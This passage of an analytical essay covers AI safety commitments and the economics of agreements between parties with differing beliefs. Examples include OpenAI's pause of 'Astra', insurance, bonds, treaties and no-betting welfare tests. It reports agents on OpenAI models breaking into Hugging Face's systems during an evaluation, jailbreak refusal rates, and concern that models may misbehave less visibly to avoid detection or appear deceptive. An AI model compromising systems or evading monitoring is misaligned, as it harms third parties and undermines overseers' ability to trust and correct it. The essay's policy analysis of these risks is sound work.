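|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Might be Critical | Paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Might be Critical | Reported a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | No new assessment | Restarted the large run |
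| 1 September | Critical | Announced that it would release Astra soon, with limited access to its most advanced cyber capabilities |

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that some training and testing continued under the strictest controls while many other tasks waited. Whether this kept the promise depends on when the promise began to apply. If it applied only once OpenAI had declared Astra Critical, the company complied, because by then it had described the safeguards that such a model needs and judged that Astra had them. If it applied as soon as OpenAI had good reason to think Astra might have reached the threshold, the company did not comply, because a full halt was due from 7 August until it had specified those safeguards.

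OpenAI deserves some credit for declaring its own product dangerous, delaying expensive research, and accepting monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. But it decided whether Astra had reached the threshold, what safeguards this called for, and whether Astra had them. It restarted the large run four days before announcing its verdict. Under the 2025 framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

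The standard for the safeguards was also vague. AI Lab Watch had complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't state how much assurance the safeguards must provide. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI had not promised a figure to compare it with. If an attacker tried ten different tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, there would be a 59% chance that at least one got past the model's refusals. OpenAI has other layers of protection, so the overall risk is lower, and a written standard would have to cover all the layers together.

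A break-in seems to have slowed OpenAI down more than the test results did. During a cyber evaluation, agents running on other OpenAI models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused many uses of its most advanced models in its research systems, and it describes the two-week training pause as a response to this incident.

One of the new internal rules is a better contingent agreement than the framework because it sets a deadline and says in advance what happens in case of doubt. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

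Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. So both companies revised their commitments as their models approached the thresholds. Two cases don't establish a rule, but the developer in the example would have the same incentive to revise. It expected to lose 6 when it thought the capability unlikely, but once the model has the capability, it would lose 100 by keeping its promise. The benefits of signing are in the past by then, so only a penalty above 100 gives a purely self-interested developer a reason to comply.

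### Deposits, insurance and bonds

Breaking a public promise damages only the promiser's reputation. Governments can add to that penalty, and Anthropic notes that California, New York and the EU have begun to require developers of the most advanced AI to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. But requiring developers to publish a framework doesn't settle who should judge whether a model has reached the trigger.

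The parties could ask the developer to deposit 150 with a trustee and forfeit the money if it goes past the trigger without the safeguards. A developer that means to comply doesn't expect to lose the deposit, but if tying up the money costs 3% a year, that is 22.5 over five years, more than the cost of the restrictions it was trying to avoid. The government could pay interest on the deposit to make the deal worthwhile. If the government thought it had only an even chance of proving a breach, the deposit would need to be above 200.

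*Liability* makes a developer pay for harm after the fact, even if it has signed nothing. Like the promise to the town, it deters a developer only as far as the developer expects harm, and a bankrupt one can't pay. Compulsory *insurance* deals with both problems. In the deal with the town, where the developer would gain 5 and a failure would cost 100, suppose an insurer puts the chance of failure at 0.03, between the developer's 0.01 and the town's 0.10, and adds half again for its costs and profit:

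| | Without extra monitoring | With monitoring that prevents four failures in five |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's estimate of the chance of failure | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| Premium for 100 of cover | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Developer's gain after the premium | 0.5 | 4.1, less the cost of monitoring |

Monitoring now saves the developer 3.6. When the developer owed the full 100 itself, monitoring saved it only 0.8 by its own estimate. The town also has a payer that is less likely to go bankrupt. But an insurer's belief can prevent a deal that the developer and the town would both have accepted. If the insurer put the chance at 0.05, the premium would be 7.5 and the developer would stay out of the town, although a direct promise of 100 would have satisfied both sides.

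Insurance works best when failures are independent, but copies of one AI system can fail together. If 1,000 towns use the same system and the insurer collects 4,500 in premiums, a single flaw that affects every town would leave the insurer owing 100,000.

Insurers that cover hurricanes and earthquakes face the same problem, and they deal with part of it through *catastrophe bonds*. Investors give the whole sum to a trustee in advance. They receive interest and an extra return, but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Someone who thinks a mass failure has a 0.5% chance each year would take that risk for an extra 3% a year, while someone who thinks the chance is 5% would rather be the one paid if it happens. The bond would therefore draw its money from the people least worried about AI, and the return they demanded would show roughly how worried they were. But it would need a clear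 trigger, which the METR case shows can be hard to write.

### When nobody could collect

Compensation is useless for the worst outcomes. No one would be left to receive a payment after human extinction, and a smaller catastrophe might destroy the courts and banks needed to enforce it.

Parties who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe that ends the world can bet on it if the sceptic pays first. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2040 at 1% and a worried party puts it at 20%. The sceptic gives the worried party 100 now, and the worried party repays an amount R in 2040 if the world still exists. Ignoring ordinary interest, the sceptic expects to gain if 0.99 × R is more than 100, and the worried party expects to gain if 0.8 × R is less than 100, so both would accept any R between about 101 and 125. The worried party could spend the money on safety research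 while it still helped, but would have to be able to repay in 2040. The deal also gives AI developers no reason to be careful.

Alternatively, the terms can depend on an early indicator, such as a failed test or a break-in. Suppose both parties agree that the indicator would appear before 80% of catastrophes, and also agree on how often it gives false alarms.

| Event | Sceptic's probability | Worried party's probability | Ratio |
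|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Indicator with a 10% false-alarm rate | 10.7% | 24% | 2.2 |
| Indicator with a 1% false-alarm rate | 1.8% | 16.8% | 9.4 |

The parties disagree less about how likely the noisier indicator is to appear, because most of the sceptic's probability comes from false alarms. For each 100 promised, the sceptic would expect to pay 10.7 and the worried party would expect to receive 24, so their disagreement about catastrophe creates much less room for a deal. The best question found in the Forecasting Research Institute's project would have brought its two camps only about one percentage point closer, which suggests that good indicators are scarce. It therefore makes more sense for an indicator to trigger safeguards, which can still prevent the harm, than to trigger large payments.

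Some indicators also become less informative as models improve. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly overt misbehaviour, because this suggested that worse tendencies would show up too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the models could have learnt to avoid detection. A contract that pays out only on detected misbehaviour would treat such models as safe. To avoid this, the parties can require positive evidence of safety, as Anthropic has done since 2024 by requiring a case that its models are far enough from its thresholds. Paying out on detected misbehaviour would also punish developers for looking for it, so the parties can fine developers for incidents they fail to report and respond to reported incidents only with tighter safeguards.

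People may also stop finding an indicator alarming once it appears. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, argues that someone writing a commitment in 2020 would have called for a pause if AI appeared to deceive people or pretend to have the right goals. Models have since done this, or nearly, and development has continued. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody signed such a commitment, and a developer negotiating one would have asked for a narrower trigger than "looks deceptive". But it shows why the parties should write the trigger down while they still disagree about whether it will happen.

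### Agreements between countries

Governments could use the same approach. Transformer reports that a group of prominent researchers has proposed a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as particular capabilities or harms, to policy responses. A government could adopt such a blueprint on its own, and its parties or agencies wouldn't have to agree beforehand on which conditions will arise.

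*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024) applies the idea between states. Its supporters want commitments that take effect when AI comes too close to escaping human control, and they would leave it to the AI safety institutes of the UK, the US, China and other countries to decide when that is. A reader objected that this left the crucial details for later. The objection is fair, although some delegation is unavoidable because nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance. The treaty would still have to specify what happens when the institutes disagree. Suppose there are three, and each independently recognises 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones:

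| Institutes needed to trigger the treaty | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of stopping a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | 27% |
| Two of three | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

A two-of-three rule looks like the best compromise, but the institutes belong to the governments that the treaty would bind. If an institute never flagged its own country's models, the chance of stopping a dangerous model from that country would fall from 90% to 64%.

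*There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, another posting of the same proposal, argues that the signatories would have an interest in verifying each other's compliance. They would, but each would also have an interest in hiding its own most advanced models, especially if it expected to reach the trigger first. A state might let a rival's institute test an unreleased model if the institute could report only whether the model had reached the trigger. This would protect the state's secrets, but its own experts would have to trust a result they couldn't check, so the states would need to agree on the test and its scoring beforehand.

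## Which unanimous choices should still be binding?

Whoever carries out such an agreement, whether an institute, a trustee or the designer of an AI system, can't tell from the signatures alone whether it benefits the parties or only lets them bet against each other. Refusing every agreement between parties with different beliefs would also rule out the developer's promise to compensate the town, which seems sensible. Economists have therefore looked for tests that let most unanimous choices stand and screen out mere bets.

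### One belief that would suit everyone

Gilboa and colleagues proposed the *no-betting* test. A new arrangement *no-betting Pareto dominates* the existing one if it meets two conditions:

- every party that it affects prefers it, by that party's own belief and utility;
- there is at least one belief under which all those parties would still prefer it if they all held that belief.

An arrangement affects a party if the party cares about the change in at least one state. The shared belief is hypothetical, so nobody has to hold it.

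The flood gates contract fails because no single probability of X would lead both towns to sign. The cake policy fails in the same way when compared with an even split. If red has probability r, getting the whole cake when it looks red is worth 30r to Alice, which beats the 20 she gets from half a cake only if r is above two-thirds. Bob prefers the policy only if r is below one-third.

The compensation deal passes. If the developer pays K when the system fails, it expects to gain as long as the chance of failure is below 5/K. When K is above 100, the town gets back more than it loses, so it expects to gain at any chance above zero. For K = 200, both would expect to gain if they agreed that the chance was 0.01 or 0.02. Some such probability exists for every K between 100 and 500. The developer and the town disagree about the chance of failure, but they would sign the same deal if both accepted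 the developer's figure.

The test also leaves room for ordinary investment. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) describes a founder who gives her company a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own $1 million on it. An investor who puts the chance at 30% supplies the money in return for half the profit. He will gain $4.5 million or lose $1 million, so he would accept at any probability above about 18%. The founder would accept at any probability above zero, so both would accept at any shared probability above about 18%.

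Gilboa and colleagues distrust agreements that depend on someone being mistaken, but they want to change the Pareto principle as little as possible. Their test therefore sets aside a unanimous preference only when no single belief could justify it for everyone. A practical advantage is that the observer needs to know the parties' utilities but not their beliefs.

### How to recognise a bet

Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when the new arrangement raises the weighted sum of the affected parties' utilities in at least one state, whatever weights are used. An arrangement therefore fails if any one set of weights gives no gain in any state. With equal weights, the flood controller lowers the sum by 10 in both X and Y. No such weights exist for the compensation deal. If the developer has any weight, the sum rises when the system works, and if only the town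 counts, it rises when the system fails.

The proof uses a game in which one player picks a state and the other picks a party. The first player receives what that party would gain in that state, or pays what it would lose. A shared belief that suits everyone is a way of picking states at random that wins on average whichever party the other player picks. By the minimax theorem, such a belief exists exactly when, for every random choice of party, the first player has a reply that wins on average. That reply can always be a single state.

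A small change in the payoffs can decide whether any shared belief would make the contract suit both towns. With the wall that cuts East's loss in X from 20 to 5, the contract narrowly fails, because East gains only if the probability of X is below two-thirds and West gains only if it is above two-thirds. If a slightly better wall cut the loss to 4, East would gain at any probability below 0.71, so a shared belief of 0.7 would suit both towns.

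When parties agree to an arrangement that fails the test, they also reveal that their beliefs conflict. A bookmaker who sees both towns choose the AI can infer that West's probability for X is above two-thirds and East's is below one-third. She can offer West a bet that pays 9 if the river is in X and loses 11 if it is in Y, and offer East the same bet with X and Y swapped. If the towns judge money by its expected amount, both will accept, and she will make 2 in either state. Gilboa and colleagues prove that this kind of bet is always possible after a failed test, provided that the parties' wealth doesn't already depend on the state. A bookmaker can't infer such a bet from the compensation deal, because the parties could have signed it while holding the same belief.

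### Beliefs that nobody holds

The most obvious objection is that a far-fetched belief can justify a bad deal. Suppose the flood gates contract includes a state Z, in which the AI finds a way to end flooding for good, worth 1,000 to each town. Neither town thinks Z is possible. But if both gave it a probability of 1% and considered X and Y equally likely otherwise, each would value the AI at 0.99 × (−5) + 0.01 × 1,000 = 5.05, so the contract would pass the test. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and conclude that whoever applies the test must define the states with care. This is hard when the policy concerns AI, because a developer can easily describe a future in which its system benefits everyone enormously.

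They allow beliefs that no party holds because when the parties disagree, at least one is wrong, and all of them may be. In their example, Amy gives three states probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and Bruce gives them 0.3, 0.325 and 0.375. Both want a trade that benefits Amy if state 1 is likelier than state 3, and Bruce if state 2 is likelier than state 1. The trade would benefit both under shared probabilities of 0.325, 0.375 and 0.3. It wouldn't under any mixture of their actual beliefs, because state 2 would have to be likelier than state 3, and neither of them thinks it is. It would be odd to reject the trade over such a small difference, but the same reasoning doesn't justify a belief in Z.

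Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, keeps both no-betting conditions and adds a restriction. If all the parties give an event the same probability, the shared belief must give it that probability too. In his example, Alice and Bob bet on the filling of a pillow:

| Filling | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Result for Alice | Result for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose down | 0.1 | 0.1 | +30 | +30 |
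| Feathers | 0.1 | 0.8 | −100 | +10 |
| Polyester | 0.8 | 0.1 | +10 | −100 |

Each expects to gain 1. The bet passes the no-betting test, because both would expect to gain if they both gave goose down a probability of 0.7 and feathers 0.2. But they agree that goose down has a probability of 0.1. Under any belief that gives it this probability, they lose 75 between them on average, so at least one of them loses on average. The bet therefore fails the belief-consistent test. The flood gates contract with state Z also fails, since both towns give Z a probability of zero.

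Qu's restriction applies only if the parties agree exactly. If East gave Z a chance of one in a million and West gave it none, a shared belief could again give it 1%. A more robust rule would keep the shared probability of each event within the range of the parties' own probabilities. Either rule requires the designer to know the parties' beliefs, which Qu accepts will be difficult.

### Judging by every reasonable belief

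In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) describe a planner who knows that some of the parties have distorted beliefs, perhaps through overconfidence, but can't tell which ones. She treats every mixture of the parties' beliefs as reasonable, so for the river she considers every probability of X from 0.2 to 0.8. She prefers one arrangement to another if it is *belief-neutral superior*, meaning that its expected total utility is at least as high under all the reasonable beliefs and higher under at least one.

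In one example, two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, bet $100 on whether a pillow's filling was natural. Each was 90% sure he was right. They could find out only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner had to pay $50 for a new one. Each therefore expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35. But the $100 would only change hands, so together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on the new pillow.

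The flood controller case has the same structure. If the towns count equally, the AI loses 10 in total under every belief, so manual control is belief-neutral superior. Under West's belief, the AI is worth 4 to West and −14 to East, so the designer would have to count West more than 3.5 times as heavily as East to favour it. Under East's belief, she would have to count East more than 3.5 times as heavily as West.

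Brunnermeier and colleagues offer a version based on Pareto comparisons for planners who don't want to choose weights. An arrangement is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative would be better for at least one party and worse for none. The alternative can differ from one belief to another. Under Stiglitz's belief, the pillow bet was worth $35 to him and −$85 to Wilson, so both would have done better if Wilson had given him $80 and they had left the pillow alone. Under Wilson's belief, Stiglitz would pay Wilson instead.

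The belief-neutral test is more intrusive than the no-betting test. If the flood gates contract fails the no-betting test, the towns' agreement no longer shows that the AI is better, but it doesn't follow that manual control is better, since neither town wants it. The belief-neutral test ranks manual control higher because it ignores what each town expects based on its own beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues justify this by assuming that the parties have processed information badly, and they set aside disagreements that come from different priors. Their justification is therefore weak for parties who have shared their evidence and still disagree.

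The belief-neutral test often gives no verdict. Suppose Wilson had been 90% sure the pillow was poisonous, and taking a poisonous pillow out of use had been worth $100. The bet would have lost $35 on average under Stiglitz's belief and gained $85 under Wilson's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene in such cases. The compensation deal is another example. The payment K only moves money from the developer to the town, so their combined gain is 5 − 100p, where p is the chance of failure. This is 4 under the developer's belief and −5 under the town's, and it changes sign at p = 0.05.

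Gayer and colleagues consider a much stricter test, *unanimity Pareto dominance*, which requires every party to gain under every party's belief. In their example, a father asks his daughter whether she is trading in good faith. If she trusts her own forecast, she must think her partner is making a mistake. The compensation deal fails this test on any terms, because the town believes the two sides together will lose 5. The test seems too strict, since the town isn't exploiting the developer, which has studied its own system and can absorb the loss if it is wrong.

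| | Flood gates: AI or manual control | Cake: policy based on colour or even split | Compensation K: deployment or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party gains if | X is likelier than 2/3 (West) | red is likelier than 2/3 (Alice) | failure is less likely than 5/K (developer) |
| The other gains if | X is less likely than 1/3 (East) | red is less likely than 1/3 (Bob) | failure is possible at all (town) |
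| Combined gain | −10 in either state | −10 in either state | 5 − 100p |
| Ex ante Pareto principle | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| No-betting | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Belief-consistent | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Unanimity | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Belief-neutral | Rejected | Rejected | Undecided |

The belief-neutral test can also justify rules that nobody would choose individually. Brunnermeier and colleagues discuss motorists who all know the average accident rate but think that accidents happen to other people. The same could be true of AI developers. Suppose each of ten developers thinks that its own system has a 1% chance of failing and that each of the others has an 11% chance, so all agree that the average is 10%. A failure costs 100, and monitoring that prevents it costs 2 per system. No developer would buy the monitoring, because each expects it to save only 1. But since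 the average is 10% under every mixture of their beliefs, monitoring all ten systems would cost 20 and save 100 in expectation. A requirement to monitor is therefore belief-neutral superior, even though each developer would want an exemption.

### Insurance that looks like a bet

The no-betting test can also reject agreements that protect people. Suppose West's harvest is worth 10 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one, and East's is the reverse. A shared reservoir would give each town 4 every year. West would gain on average only if the chance of a dry year were below 0.4, and East only if it were above 0.6. No single probability makes both towns gain, so the reservoir fails the test. But the towns may want it because they have no idea how likely a dry year is.

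In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson (2022) adapt the test to parties like these, who have a set of possible probabilities and judge each option by its worst expected result within that set. If the towns think the chance of a dry year could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, each town's worst expected harvest is 3, which is less than the reservoir's 4. Under the extended test, it is enough that, for some shared set of probabilities, every party's worst expected result is at least as good under the new arrangement as under the old one.

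The extension still doesn't approve the flood controller or the cake policy. Gilboa and Samuelson prove that it makes no difference when the existing arrangement gives each party the same result in every state, as manual control and an even split do. However, it can approve very wasteful caution. If the shared set includes every probability from 0 to 1, each town's worst expected harvest is zero. A reservoir that gave each town only 1 would then pass, although the towns would lose 8 of their combined harvest of 10 every year. Only extremely cautious towns would ask for such a reservoir, but the designer would have no grounds under the test to object.

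Insurance can also look like a bet if the observer underestimates how much a loss hurts. Suppose a household pays 6 for flood insurance that pays out 100, and the insurer spends 2 on administration. The insurer gains if the chance of a flood is below 0.04. If the household cared only about expected money, it would gain only if the chance were above 0.06, so no shared belief would benefit both sides and the policy would fail the test. But if 100 after a flood is worth twice as much to the household as 100 now, it gains at any chance above 0.03, and both sides gain at a shared belief of 0.035.

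Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator who prescribes the utility functions and expects more caution from a pension fund than from an investment bank. Anyone more vulnerable than their prescribed function assumes may appear to be gambling.

The observer can just as easily make the opposite error. As discussed under state-dependent utility, East's choices are also consistent with sharing West's belief and valuing the AI at −5 in X and +40 in Y. In that case, East gains whenever the probability of X is below 0.89, so both towns gain under any shared belief between 0.67 and 0.89. The flood controller would then pass the no-betting test, although neither town's choices have changed. The observer therefore can't apply the test using choices alone.

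### Bets inside larger deals

An agreement can contain both a real gain and a bet. Suppose the developer asks the town for 20 up front and offers to pay it 500 if the system fails. The town gains only if the chance of failure is above 0.05, and the developer gains only if it is below 0.05. No single probability makes both gain, so the deal fails the no-betting test. If the developer asks for 15 instead, the town gains above 0.0375 and the developer gains below 0.04. The deal now passes because deploying the system creates a gain that both can share if the chance of failure is between those two values.

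To expose a bet, the designer should compare a proposal with the best available version that contains no bet, as well as with doing nothing. Here, that version pays the town 100 on failure and 2 up front. Moving from it to the larger deal only transfers money between the two sides, so no shared belief could make both want the move.

Deciding step by step can instead hide a bet. In an example adapted from Gayer and colleagues, West is certain that the state is X and East is certain that it is Y. An interim plan gives West +2 in X and −1 in Y, and gives East −3 in X and +2 in Y. A final plan gives West +4 in X and −4 in Y, and gives East −4 in X and +4 in Y.

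| Change | Shared probabilities of X that suit both towns |
|---|---|
| From manual control to the interim plan | between 1/3 and 2/5 |
| From the interim plan to the final plan | between 3/5 and 2/3 |
| From manual control to the final plan | none |

Both steps pass, but together they amount to a bet. Gayer and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step only redistributes a fixed total within each state. AI policies rarely meet that condition because they usually change the total. Parties who amend a policy repeatedly should therefore test each version against both the original and the previous version.

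### Who should apply the tests, and how

Gilboa and colleagues are cautious about policy, but they suggest that a regulator could require the parties to a large merger or financial deal to present the possible states, what each party stands to gain or lose, and a single belief under which nobody loses. They find the case for this requirement strongest for institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds. A town council is in much the same position.

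The no-betting test seems the best starting point for most negotiated AI policies, as long as nobody relies on states that every party dismisses. It leaves useful disagreements alone and doesn't assume that anyone is irrational. The belief-neutral test is more useful as a warning. If an arrangement loses under every reasonable belief, a designer acting for people who didn't sign has a good reason to refuse it. But an inconclusive result is no reason to block a deal that passes the no-betting test.

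Neither test gives her a complete ranking. She can use them to judge a proposed change, but if several proposals pass, or none do, she needs some other principle to choose between them.

Computation is another obstacle. Gayer and colleagues show that linear programming can quickly check whether a suitable belief exists. But the time depends on the number of states, and an AI policy may involve billions of them if each possible history of observations counts as a state.

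The parties can avoid this search by proposing the shared belief themselves, as in the imagined merger review. The designer then only has to simulate the policy under that belief to estimate what it is worth to each party. If the parties can't find a belief under which they all gain, one may still exist, but they have given her no reason to think that their agreement is more than a bet.

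## Can beliefs and values be combined separately?

The tests for bets apply to one proposal at a time. A designer who has to rank every policy needs a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome. The obvious method is to average the towns' probabilities and, separately, add up their utilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser showed that no method that combines beliefs and values separately can respect every unanimous choice unless it adopts one party's beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues, who used the duel to argue that a group need not respect all of those choices, also proved a result for groups that respect only some of them.

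They apply the Pareto principle only to policies whose outcomes have probabilities that all the parties agree on. If every party is indifferent between two such policies, the group must be indifferent too. This holds exactly when

u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b

p₀ = v₁p₁ + … + vₙpₙ

where u₀ and p₀ are the group's utility and belief, and the v's add up to 1. The a's and the v's have nothing to do with each other. A designer could take her probabilities from a hydrologist who has no stake in the river and her utilities from the towns, much as some institutions give experts and voters different jobs.

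### Why agreement on a few events is enough

It is odd that a rule about agreed probabilities should settle what to do with disputed ones. An example shows how. Suppose the riverbed has four possible configurations, and the towns disagree about each of them:

| Configuration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West's probability | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| East's probability | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

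Both towns still give "1 or 2" a probability of 0.5. Suppose one policy leads to outcome x in configurations 1 and 2 and to outcome y otherwise, and another does the reverse. Each town is indifferent between the two policies, whatever it thinks of x and y, so the designer must be indifferent as well. If she prefers one of x and y to the other, her probability for "1 or 2" must be 0.5.

A spinner that lands on green a third of the time adds a second constraint. Both towns give a probability of one-third to "configuration 4, or configuration 1 and green", since 0.2 + 0.4/3 and 0.3 + 0.1/3 are equal. By the same reasoning as before, the designer must also give it one-third. The two constraints leave her one free choice. If she gives configuration 1 a probability of 0.25, she must give 0.25 to all four, which is the equal average of the towns' beliefs. If she gives it 0.3, she must give configurations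 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.2, 0.267 and 0.233, which is the average that gives West's belief twice the weight of East's.

The general proof assumes that the parties can always divide events finely, as they can with the spinner here, so there are enough events with agreed probabilities to determine the group's belief in this way. Policies whose outcomes have agreed probabilities are Harsanyi's lotteries, so his theorem already shows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities.

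The theorem is weaker than it looks when the parties agree on very little. In the original flood gates case, with only X, Y and a spinner, the towns disagree about the probability of every event that depends on the river. Under the theorem, the designer could give X a probability of 0.9, which means putting a weight of 7/6 on West's belief and −1/6 on East's. She could also give one town all the weight in both formulas. Gilboa and colleagues point out that stronger conditions, which Harsanyi and Mongin had already used, rule out both choices.

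### What happens to the flood gates

Weighting the towns' beliefs equally gives X a probability of 0.5, which makes the AI controller worth −5 to each town. The group therefore rejects a policy that both towns accept.

Unequal weights change this result only if they are very lopsided. If West's belief has weight v, the group's probability for X is 0.2 + 0.6v. Judged by that probability, West gains only if v is above 7/9, and East only if v is below 2/9. In between, both towns lose, so the group rejects the AI however it weighs their interests. It can approve the AI only if it gives one town's belief heavy weight and also favours that town's interests.

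### Agreeing on tastes instead

Danan and colleagues restrict unanimity in the opposite way. The group must respect a shared preference only when the parties' utilities agree, up to their units, on every outcome the policies could produce. Suppose both towns want a bridge equally, and the county can commit to building it either if the river is in X or if a spinner with a 0.8 chance of green lands on green. East strictly prefers the spinner and West is indifferent, so the designer may not prefer X, and her probability for X can't exceed 0.8. If the spinner's chance of green is 0.2 instead, both towns like X at least as much as the spinner, so her probability can't be below 0.2. This rules out negative weights here, even though the towns don't agree on the probability of any event in the river.

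This weaker principle also works when each party has a range of probabilities. In the climate example, France's range for 4°C of warming is 10–50% and Britain's is 40–60%. If the European Commission must respect every settled preference the two governments share, it can use only probabilities in the overlap, 40–50%. Under the weaker principle, it can use any probability from 10% to 60%, even if France's range shrinks to 10–30% and the overlap disappears.

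The Commission may choose a single probability from this range or keep the whole range. If it keeps the range, it often cannot rank two policies without deciding how cautious to be. Danan and colleagues describe rules that value a policy at α times its worst expected result plus (1 − α) times its best. Under the developer's promise to compensate the town, the two sides together gain 4 by the developer's belief and lose 5 by the town's. The deal's value is therefore 4 − 9α, and the group approves it only if α is below 4/9. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), the group also holds a set of averages of the parties' beliefs but judges a policy by its worst expected result, so it would reject the deal.

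*Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* applies unanimity only to agreements that hold under the beliefs that the group could consider reasonable. This condition, too, is equivalent to averaging beliefs and utilities separately. Getting the same formulas from such different starting points suggests that they are not an artefact of one axiom.

### Parties who reserve judgement

A party with a range of probabilities may have no settled preference between two policies, and the Pareto principle does not take this indecision into account. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, examine the consequences of requiring the group to do so. Under their principle, if no party considers A at least as good as B, the group must not either.

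This principle is too strong. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare the status quo, worth 0 to both, with a reform. In one state the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in the other the reverse. Both think the probability of the state that favours Ann could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.8 the reform is worth 10 to Ann, and at 0.2 it is worth 10 to Bob, so neither is willing to call the status quo at least as good. But the reform lowers their combined payoff by 40 in either state. Their agreement is spurious even though they have identical beliefs, because each withholds judgement on the basis of a different probability from the same range. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if utilities are independent, the principle lets a group give weight to several parties' interests only if those parties share one precise belief.

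They therefore keep the principle only for choices on which tastes agree. Suppose the reform is now worth 30 to both politicians in the first state and −70 to both in the second, so it is worthwhile if the first state's probability is above 0.7. Ann's range for that probability is 0.6–0.8 and Bob's is 0.2–0.3. Both ranges include values below 0.7, so neither politician considers the reform at least as good as the status quo. A group that settled on 0.8, which Danan and colleagues' principle allows, would overrule them both. Under the new principle, for every way of picking one probability from each politician's range, the group's own range must include some weighted average of the two. Here the group can meet this requirement with any single probability between 0.3 and 0.6.

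Oddly, the group has less freedom when the ranges overlap. France and Britain both consider every figure from 40% to 50% possible, so the Commission has to keep them all and can't settle on one. This seems honest, since the Commission would otherwise claim more confidence than either government has. But an AI must do something at every step, so its designer would still need a rule such as the degree of caution α to choose between the policies that the range leaves unranked. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, prove a corresponding result for parties who are unsure of their own utilities, such as a town that doesn't know how badly a flood would hurt it.

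### Two ways to pool, and when to do it

The weighted average in these theorems is called a *linear pool*. The main alternative, the *logarithmic pool*, raises each party's probability for a state to the power of that party's weight, multiplies the results across parties, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1 across states. With two states and equal weights, this means taking the geometric mean of the parties' odds.

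Both pools combine 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.5, but they give different results once evidence arrives. As before, a gauge reading of X raises West's probability to 0.94 (odds of 16 to 1) and East's to 0.5 (even odds).

| Probability of X | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reading | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After the reading, if the designer pools first and then updates | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After the reading, if the towns update first and she then pools | 0.72 | 0.80 |

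With a linear pool, the order of pooling and updating matters because the reading is also evidence about which town's beliefs are more accurate. West had given the reading a probability of 0.68 and East 0.32, so updating the pooled belief shifts the towns' weights to 0.68 and 0.32. The updated pooled probability is 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.80. Polling the towns again and weighting them equally ignores that evidence.

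This can make a designer act against her own plan. If opening a gate is worthwhile only when the probability of X is above 0.75, she might plan to open it after a reading of X, then poll the towns after the reading, get 0.72 and leave it shut. Critics have taken this as a reason to abandon linear pooling. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, replies that we should expect the order of pooling and updating to matter. In his example, Alice gives "no outbreak" of a disease a probability of 0.9 and "mild outbreak" 0.1, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When both learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain that it is mild. Someone who hears only their new opinions would give mild and severe equal chances, but someone who had averaged their original beliefs before updating would give mild only one chance in eleven, because Alice had thought any outbreak unlikely and so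 proved a poor predictor.

Yang proposes that the order of combining the parties' views and updating on evidence should be irrelevant only when the parties gave the same probability to every state that the evidence rules out. The evidence then can't favour one party over another. The linear pool is the only method that meets this condition and three others: the group respects the parties' unanimity about choices, responds in the expected direction when they all become more optimistic, and obeys Savage's axiom that the states in which two policies coincide shouldn't affect their ranking. If the order must never matter, the only method that meets the conditions is dictatorship.

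This is a convincing defence of linear pooling. It implies that a designer who uses a linear pool should combine the parties' models once, when they sign, and let the AI update the combination, rather than keep averaging the parties' latest opinions with the original weights.

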